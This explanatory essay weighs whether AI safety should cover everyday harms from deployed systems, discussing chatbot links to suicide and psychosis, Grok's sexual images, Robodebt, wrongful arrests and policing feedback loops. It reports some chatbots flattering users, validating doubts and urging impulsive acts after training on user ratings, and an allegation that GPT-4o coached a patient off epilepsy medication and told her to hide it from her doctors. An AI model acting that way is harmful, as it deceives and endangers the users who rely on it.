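Some of the people a detector flags may not be suicidal. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. It will flag 999 people by mistake, so more than half of its alarms will be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and tolerates some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

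More importantly, the 1.8 million are people in distress, most of whom would presumably be in distress without ChatGPT. In federal surveys, about 5% of American adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year. To estimate how many people ChatGPT harms, we would need to know how often it responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. OpenAI's tests don't provide this information. Its newer model failed in about 9% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the company chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong.

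Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT makes things worse for one in 1,000 of the 1.8 million and better for one in 100. It would then harm 1,800 people a week and help 18,000. If the rates were swapped, it would harm ten times as many people as it helped. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth, and OpenAI may not have it either. But at this scale, even a very low rate of harm could affect a lot of people.

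### Sexual images

With sexual deepfakes, there is much less doubt about what the AI did, because the picture would not exist without it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and its estimate doesn't measure how many real people were depicted or how many of them had agreed.

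The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material and gets it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The true number could be far higher, because the count includes only videos its analysts found. The figures also don't measure how many of the people who made the videos would otherwise have abused a child, edited photographs by hand, or done nothing.

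AI generates the images, but the person who asked for them shares responsibility for the harm. In the Grok case, the company ran the service itself and could have refused the requests. The developer of an open model can't refuse requests once people have downloaded it.

### Wrongful arrests, debts and refusals

Causation is clearest in a case that involved hardly any AI. From 2015, Australia's government used a program, later nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits until June, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government would then demand money that the person didn't owe. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

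The software calculated averages, as officials had designed it to. The case is strong evidence that automated decisions can hurt a great many people before anyone stops them. It is weaker evidence about AI, and a supporter of the narrow scope could fairly ask why a field that studies neural networks should deal with a flawed calculation.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's camera. They held him for about 30 hours. The software had produced the wrong name, and officers had failed to check it properly. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match.

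The evidence on health insurance is much weaker. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) cites an allegation that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an AI model with "a massive error rate" to deny claims. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit put the rate at 90%, but that is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and they say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 100,000 people were refused, 200 appealed and 180 won, that would prove 180 mistakes. The other 99,800 refusals might include thousands more, or very few if the people with good cases were the ones who appealed. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

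### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) revealed a mistake made that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Israel National News (2026) reports in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* that the analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion in the usual format for intelligence, and that the resulting report circulated among military officials.

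Aircraft were in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board when officials took a closer look at the intelligence and found the error. One source thought the error had "almost started a war". The account relies on anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the cargo actually was or whether the chatbot was a commercial one. If the account is right, the AI caused the false report, and the analyst and everyone who passed it on contributed to the danger. No one was injured, so this was a near miss.

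Another often-cited case from the same war is the American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Grossman blames the military's reliance on AI for choosing targets. The military did use AI to select targets on a large scale. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that commanders never saw an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site, a former naval facility, because it was in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. A good automated check might have caught the mistake. AI may have contributed by speeding up the process, but nobody has shown that it did, and supporters of the wide scope weaken their case when they count this as an AI failure.

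### What incident databases count

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news stories and reports that people send in, so counting the entries may not show the size of the problem. The databases are useful for showing that a type of failure has happened and for finding similar cases. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot could look up what went wrong elsewhere.

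AI incident databases are much worse at showing how often something happens. An airline regulator can divide accidents by the number of flights, but an AI incident database has no total number of uses to divide by. A rise in entries could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. The Danish psychiatric patients would probably never have appeared in one individually, because their doctors' notes are private.

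Entries also vary enormously in size. Robodebt could be counted as one incident or 470,000. Some entries involve no harm at all. *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's monitor. Its AI-generated summary covers some export controls and a speech about the dangers of AI, and according to the explanation for including it, the source article "does not report any actual harm". The monitor records hazards as well as incidents, so including the entry isn't exactly a mistake, but treating every entry as a harm would overstate the number of harms.

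### Why an engineer might call these safety failures

Supporters of the wide scope argue that serious harms from deployed systems are a matter for AI *safety* by comparing AI with industries where safety has long been a profession. They need this argument because the seriousness of a harm doesn't by itself make it a safety matter.

The US Defense Department's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment, with no minimum number of victims. Engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability. The most severe grade, "catastrophic", includes anything that could kill one person, whereas California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people. An engineer trained on the military standard would not dismiss several suicides linked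 to a product as too few to be a safety problem.

The comparison also requires the harm to result from something a developer could have done differently, and there is good evidence of this for chatbots. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, describes a *JAMA Psychiatry* study in which several versions of ChatGPT were given prompts of the kind a psychotic person might write. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers thought unacceptable for clinical use. When OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in 2025, the share of acceptable replies on its test of difficult mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI wrote and graded that test, and it measured replies rather than what happened to users. Still, such a large change from retraining makes it hard for the company to claim that the old behaviour was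 unavoidable.

Companies also make design decisions about how human their chatbots seem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people's natural habit of seeing minds in machines from the deliberate use of names, voices and emotional language that encourages it.

Testing may be at fault too. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that most safety tests examine one reply at a time, while emotional harm often develops over weeks of conversation in which no single reply looks wrong. A test of single replies will pass a chatbot that causes this kind of harm.

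The engineering comparison has two problems, and the first is misuse. If a driver deliberately runs somebody over, we don't usually call it a failure of car safety, and a man who makes sexual images of a colleague is also misusing a product. Engineers would reply that they guard against misuse they can foresee, which is why medicine bottles have child-resistant caps. That reply works well for Grok, where the misuse was easy to predict.

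The harder problem for supporters of the wide scope is that the military definition, which covers death, injury and damage, doesn't obviously cover a biased hiring program or an insulting stereotype. It does fit suicides, seizures and perhaps Robodebt. Supporters who rely on traditional safety engineering therefore get a scope much wider than SB 53's, but it leaves out a good part of what AI ethics researchers study unless they also argue that unfair treatment should count as injury.

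### Whether courts and regulators already cover this

The British government has responded to the case for a wide scope by saying that other bodies deal with everyday harms, and there are many examples of such work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their separate suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August. The United States also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

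Courts can force a company to hand over chat logs and pay damages, and that threat gives other companies a reason to be careful. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt and has noticed. The man Detroit's police arrested knew that something had gone wrong, but someone an insurer's software refuses may not know that software was involved.

Medical regulation also leaves a gap, because in both America and Europe, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a program for reducing a patient's dose of epilepsy medicine would normally have to satisfy a medical regulator. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that before she died, GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day plan for coming off her epilepsy medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient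 off Medication* (2026)). OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the usual checks on medical software wouldn't apply before release.

This use is common and foreseeable. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 American adults under 50, found that about 35% reported using AI at least weekly for mental health support. Østergaard complains that companies decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough. This still seems largely true of general-purpose chatbots before release, although several states have proposed or passed rules on companion apps.

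All this supports the premise that existing law leaves gaps, but it doesn't show that an AI safety institute should fill them. Governments could instead change the definition of a medical device or give the medical regulator more staff. The better argument for involving safety institutes is that they already test the models before release, whereas a medical regulator would be starting from scratch. That argument applies to chatbots built on frontier models, but not to Robodebt.

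### How hard it is to isolate AI's contribution

Researchers can measure an AI system's effect on suicide, psychosis or wrongful arrest across many cases, even when they can't be sure what caused a particular one. Defendants will point out that these harms all have many causes. But doctors know that smoking causes most lung cancer, even though they usually can't say which patients' cancers it caused.

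Nobody has done the equivalent research for chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They hope to find patterns that could predict a crisis. This would be better than searching doctors' notes for the word "ChatGPT", because the logs show what the chatbot wrote and when, but it still wouldn't be an experiment. A company could run something much closer to an experiment by changing its model for some users before others, and OpenAI could use its data to look for rare harms that no university trial could detect.

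Supporters of the narrow scope can't easily argue that safety institutes should wait for better evidence of harms from deployed systems, because they want to act on the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic, for which the evidence is even thinner. They would have to argue instead that pandemics are much worse and can't be reversed.

### What developers have learned from real harm

The remaining premise is that developers can learn things from observed harms that they can't learn from hypothetical ones. The chatbot cases are a fair example. OpenAI had long tested its models for responses about suicide and self-harm. In 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models, and built a set of very long conversations to test whether its safeguards wore off. Perhaps somebody could have thought of these tests in advance, but companies mostly didn't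 run them until users came to harm.

The false intelligence report is also relevant to designing human oversight for more dangerous systems. People often propose to keep AI safe by having a human check its work, but Bengio and colleagues warn of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. In this case several people could have checked, but the second use of AI had given the mistake the format of a normal report.

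Yet attending only to what has already happened would have served people badly in the last 18 months. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute were warning the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models. The Brookings article also suggested that work on today's misbehaving models might provide clues to later dangers, and this has held up much better. Observed harms are a good source of lessons about systems similar to those that caused them, but a poor guide to how capable the next system will be.

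### Benefits and priorities

A list of harms leaves out the people whom chatbots help. Futurism reports that the Danish researchers also found 32 patients whose use seemed constructive, compared with 38 who seemed to get worse. The two numbers aren't comparable, because a doctor is probably more likely to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation. Similarly, Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) describes overwhelmingly negative accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, but therapists mostly see people who are unwell. Making chatbots more cautious can also do harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) notes that companions give some users emotional support and that losing one may affect people differently.

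A product's benefits matter when deciding whether to ban it or how strictly to regulate it, but they don't determine whether its harms are a safety issue. A drug that saves thousands of lives still needs monitoring for side effects, and that monitoring is part of what makes the drug worth having.

A more serious objection, at least for a public institute with a fixed budget, is that a field covering everything has no priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini replied that a field can include many problems and still rank them. Safety engineers routinely rank hazards by severity and probability. They put a hazard that could kill somebody next week ahead of one that might scratch the paint, but they track both.

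Ranking gets harder as the harms become harder to observe. A tester can check whether a chatbot will write a plan for secretly giving up epilepsy medicine, and can compare its answer with that of last year's model. Ifländer and colleagues want safety to include a gradual estrangement from one's own emotions, and would count an effect as harmful "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". Such effects may be real, but it's unclear what a tester would measure in a user who feels fine.

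## How harm from a deployed system can grow with continued use

A harm that looks minor today deserves higher priority if it will grow unless people address it. Those who want AI safety to cover present-day harms as well as catastrophic risks often argue that present-day harms do grow. They can mean either that harm accumulates or that it also compounds, because existing harm causes more harm.

### A simple model

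An invented example shows the difference. Let H(t) be the number of people living with the consequences of a wrong automated decision in month t. Each month the system harms h new people, somebody puts things right for a share r of the existing cases, and each existing case causes g further cases on average. Then

H(t+1) = (1 + g − r)H(t) + h

Suppose h is 10 and r is 0.2. If old cases cause no new ones, g is 0 and the total levels off at 50, where the 20% of cases repaired equals the 10 new ones. But a wrongful debt might damage somebody's credit record and lead to another refusal, which would make g greater than 0. The table starts from 50 cases and changes only g.

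| g | Cases after ten months | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Stays at 50 |
| 0.1 | About 83 | Levels off at 100 |
| 0.2 | 150 | Grows by 10 a month without limit |
| 0.25 | About 207 | Grows without limit, faster and faster |

Harm can therefore compound and still level off, as it does when g is 0.1. It accelerates without limit only if g is greater than r. When g is close to r, small changes in either have a large effect on the total. Raising g from 0.1 to 0.19 increases the eventual total from 100 to 1,000. In the last row, repairing 30% of cases a month instead of 20% would make the total level off at 200 instead of growing without limit.

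Anyone who claims that harm compounds has to show that old harm causes new harm, because the total can rise even when it doesn't. If a company doubles its number of users, the rate of new harm may double, and the total will eventually double even if existing harm causes no further harm. Deaths can't be repaired, so the count keeps rising even if no death leads to another.

The model is crude because it keeps g constant, although a system can eventually run out of new people to harm, and people may become more careful. None of the research below measured g and r directly. Most of it tests whether a particular feedback loop exists, which is easier to establish than whether the loop adds harm faster than repair removes it.

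### Police patrols and their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send patrols. Officers find crime only where they go, and what they find becomes part of the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) modelled this with an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose the police decide where to send their only officer each morning by drawing a ball from an urn, then putting it back. The urn starts with one red ball for district A and one black ball for district B. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that district's colour. If the officer goes to A on the first day and finds a crime, the urn will hold two red balls and one black, so the chance of going to A the next day will be two in three. Finding another crime there will raise it to three in four. District B may have just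 as much crime, but the officer can't record it while in A.

If the districts have identical crime rates, the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting balls. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, that level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends the officer only to B, although a proportionate share for B would be about 52%. This shift is very slow. When B already has 90% of the balls, it gets about 90.8% of the new ones. If both districts start with equal numbers of balls and we ignore chance, A's pile has to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size before B gets 90% of the patrols. In a real city, early luck would matter far more than a one-percentage-point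 difference in crime.

The process is much faster if the software discards old records, because recent patrols then make up more of the evidence. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing per round. They compared the two districts with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program, and found that its recommendations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

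Residents can call the police even when no patrol is nearby, so giving their reports the same weight as patrol findings reduced the error, but didn't remove it. The researchers corrected the error by discarding patrol findings in proportion to how often the police go to a place. If they go to A on 90% of days, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there. The simulated patrols then matched the crime rates, so a simple filter on the data could break this loop. But the simulation assumed that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate, and the filter may fail if they don't.

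A later paper, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compared predictive software with "hot spots" policing, an older method that uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was high. The older method had a similar feedback problem. On average the predictive software was more accurate and less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier simulations.

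Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Brantingham and colleagues, which found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine the effects of long-term feedback. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The urn shows how data can give a system a false picture of the world, but a city deciding whether to use such software also has to compare it with what the police would do without it.

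### Training on users' approval

Developers can create a different loop by training a chatbot on what its users like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as an additional reward signal.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new signal, along with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

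OpenAI's standard tests of the update before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it flatters them too much. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

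Many users would probably choose to keep talking to a chatbot that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. About 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

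*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI. If that is right, some people harmed by flattery will rate it highly.

In the GPT-4o episode, ratings helped make a model more flattering, which is only one turn of this loop. The harm would have compounded if ratings of that model had made the next one even more flattering, but OpenAI withdrew the model before this could happen.

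A feedback loop may also develop between a chatbot and one user. The chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief, the user becomes more confident, and the user's next message gives the chatbot a stronger version to agree with. Dohnány and colleagues call this "bidirectional belief amplification" and propose that it can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and isolate them further. The proposal fits the psychiatric cases in which chatbots seemed to worsen delusions, but those records don't show how the beliefs developed from one message to the next. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

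### Learning a bias from an AI

People can also carry an AI's bias into judgements they make themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of the groups as sad.

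The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Suppose somebody labels photographs of faces at random, calling 53% of them sad. The faces don't help predict the labels, so a network scores highest by always guessing "sad". Glickman and Sharot's network did this when they trained it on such labels. When they used accurate labels with the same slight tilt toward "sad", its bias stayed at 3%.

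Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 51% in the first set of trials to 61% in the last. This increase did not occur when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

Without the AI, people tended to correct themselves. The original group answered "sad" 57% of the time in its first set of trials and 52% after that. In the simple model's terms, people had some natural capacity for repair, and the network's effect more than cancelled it.

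The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. They also asked people to choose the most likely financial manager from six faces. People picked the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

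This is good experimental evidence that an AI can change people's own judgement, but it doesn't show that the bias keeps growing. People in the faces experiment moved towards the network's 65% and did not pass it. The researchers also stopped after one round, without completing the loop by training a new network on the answers of people the first one had influenced. Something like this could happen outside the laboratory, since developers train models on internet material, which already includes billions of AI-generated images. Nobody yet knows how long the bias lasts once people stop seeing the AI's answers.

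The same process can improve judgement. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors in their own estimates. They also believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. This may make harm from biased systems harder to repair, because people are unlikely to correct an influence they haven't noticed.

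### Doctors' skills

If people lose skills because they rely on AI, they may become worse at catching its mistakes and so rely on it more. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews research by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI, a fall of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

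Zhou warns that other changes could explain the fall. The researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use the AI, and they did not report how long doctors spent looking. The two groups of patients also differed. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result slightly more convincing. However, the number of advanced adenomas did not change measurably.

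A larger trial in Norway did not find a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and the other three got better.

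Both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using the AI. But their trial could have missed a small lasting effect because some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase.

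*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites separate research by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, that research found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, though the doctors may have improved with experience in that time.

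None of this shows the full loop, in which weaker skills lead doctors to rely more on AI, which weakens their skills further. It also isn't clear that patients are worse off overall. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether exposure to AI may have made doctors in the comparison groups worse, which would exaggerate the advantage. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without a closer look at each trial. If the advantage is real, the loss of skill harms patients mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

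### Following chatbot users over time

Conversations with chatbots offer a more direct way to study whether effects grow. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as willing to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people. Their satisfaction seems to have fallen because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

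Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Other reactions, such as how good they felt after a session, stayed flat or declined slightly. Their preferences about where to go for advice shifted early, and the shift persisted. This looks more like a quick, lasting change than a growing harm, although three weeks may be too short to tell.

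In their year-long survey of Character.AI users, which linked continued heavy use to slightly lower well-being, Zhang and colleagues also examined whether use reinforces itself. They found that people who mainly wanted companionship at the start used the chatbots more intensively a year later, and that intensive users later sought more companionship and confided more. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

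These results fit a loop, but they also fit a stable habit. Other things being equal, someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start was only about 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. About a quarter of the people who answered the second survey (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI. Nobody knows what happened to the 743 who didn't answer, and they might have included the worst cases.

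*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial that varied how people talked to a chatbot and what they talked about. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), the updated results showed no significant effects of these differences. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people used it more.

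### Why acceptable answers can still add up

The computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu argue that safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect": people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Like Ifländer and colleagues, they think a system can pass tests of single answers and still be unsafe when people use it for months.

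The main example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, though, it learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps confirming the same story.

A test could miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the person thinks there is a 10% chance that their friends are untrustworthy, and each reply raises the odds by 2%. After one reply the chance is about 10.2%, a change no tester would notice. After 100 replies it is about 45%. This assumes that each effect lasts and that nobody talks the person out of the suspicion, which may not be true.

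Li and colleagues think gradual harm is hard to recognise for three reasons. It is hard to see, because there may be no shocking reply that someone can show to others. It is hard to attribute, since a person who grows isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because of the isolation. It is also hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a subgroup who are doing badly.

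Li and colleagues add that chatbots could create tighter feedback than social media does. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument in response to the user's latest objection. It may also remember what the user confided earlier and use it when giving advice about something else. They call this a hypothesis about what the technology makes possible, since they have no measurements showing that chatbots have larger effects than social media does.

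They don't rank gradual harms above existential threats or treat every change in a user as harm, since good advice is supposed to change people. They also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They describe how flattery could lead people to disclose more to a system, which might then exploit that information, but acknowledge that no study has established this whole sequence.

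Their point about testing is convincing, and the GPT-4o update shows that short tests can miss a problem, but it doesn't show how much gradual harm there is. Li and colleagues rightly say that difficulty in measuring a risk is no evidence that the risk is absent, though we would still need evidence that it is present. Anyone who uses trajectory neglect to explain why studies keep finding small effects should say in advance what result would change their mind.

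### The comparison with social media

Social media is a useful comparison because researchers have studied it for longer. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. This resembles the loop behind the GPT-4o update, though here approval trained people rather than a model.

In other cases, the quantity of material seems to matter more than any single item. Ifländer and colleagues attribute a teenager's suicide to the more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content that a recommendation system had shown the teenager. A reviewer checking posts one at a time could not have seen how much of this content was reaching one person.

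The broader findings are mixed. In one study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Under the "reinforcing spirals" theory from communication research, people choose content that matches their views, and that content strengthens those views. But the theory allows for other experiences to weaken the spiral, and it doesn't predict that everyone will become more extreme. Showing people opposing views on social media to reduce polarisation can instead increase it.

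These differences mean that g and r in the simple model vary from person to person. Someone with friends who disagree with the chatbot has a source of repair that an isolated person lacks. Harm could therefore compound for a small group while the average user is fine, and a survey that reports only averages would not show it.

### How quickly people repair the harm

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update is the best evidence that repair can be fast. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, it could replace the model for everyone at once. This stopped the model from encouraging more impulsive decisions, though it did not undo any that users had already made.

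Institutions can learn from such failures. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Hospitals can also stop using a tool that doesn't help. Zhou's endoscopy unit tried an AI system for three months, found no significant improvement in detection, and stopped using it.

But OpenAI noticed the faulty update quickly because the change was sudden and obvious. Milder problems can last longer. Later in 2025, GPT-5 failed most of OpenAI's difficult mental health test conversations before the company retrained it. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, but the government did not agree to repay the money until 2020. A resident of an over-policed district can't see the records used to send patrols there, so has little chance of correcting them.

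Slow repair can make a harm large even if the harm eventually stops growing. In the simple model, with 10 new cases a month and g at 0.1, the number of unrepaired cases levels off at 100 if 20% are repaired each month. If the repair rate falls to 12%, the number levels off at 500.

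## Whether accumulated harms could add up to a catastrophe

A harm that eventually levels off can still weaken a society for years, and several can do so at once. Some supporters of the wide scope think the combined damage could end in a disaster as bad as any that the narrow agenda covers. If they are right, even someone who cares only about the worst outcomes has a reason to work on deepfakes and wrongful benefit decisions.

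### Ord's definition and Kasirzadeh's alternative

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to a review of his book *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, this could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. Ord also thinks such a catastrophe must be a single event. He rules out "any combination of events that is bad in sum" and describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history".

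Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes these words as an example of the *decisive* view, in which AI would abruptly end humanity's prospects. The usual illustration is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. Her alternative is *accumulative* existential risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

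Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Disinformation spread before the blackout makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

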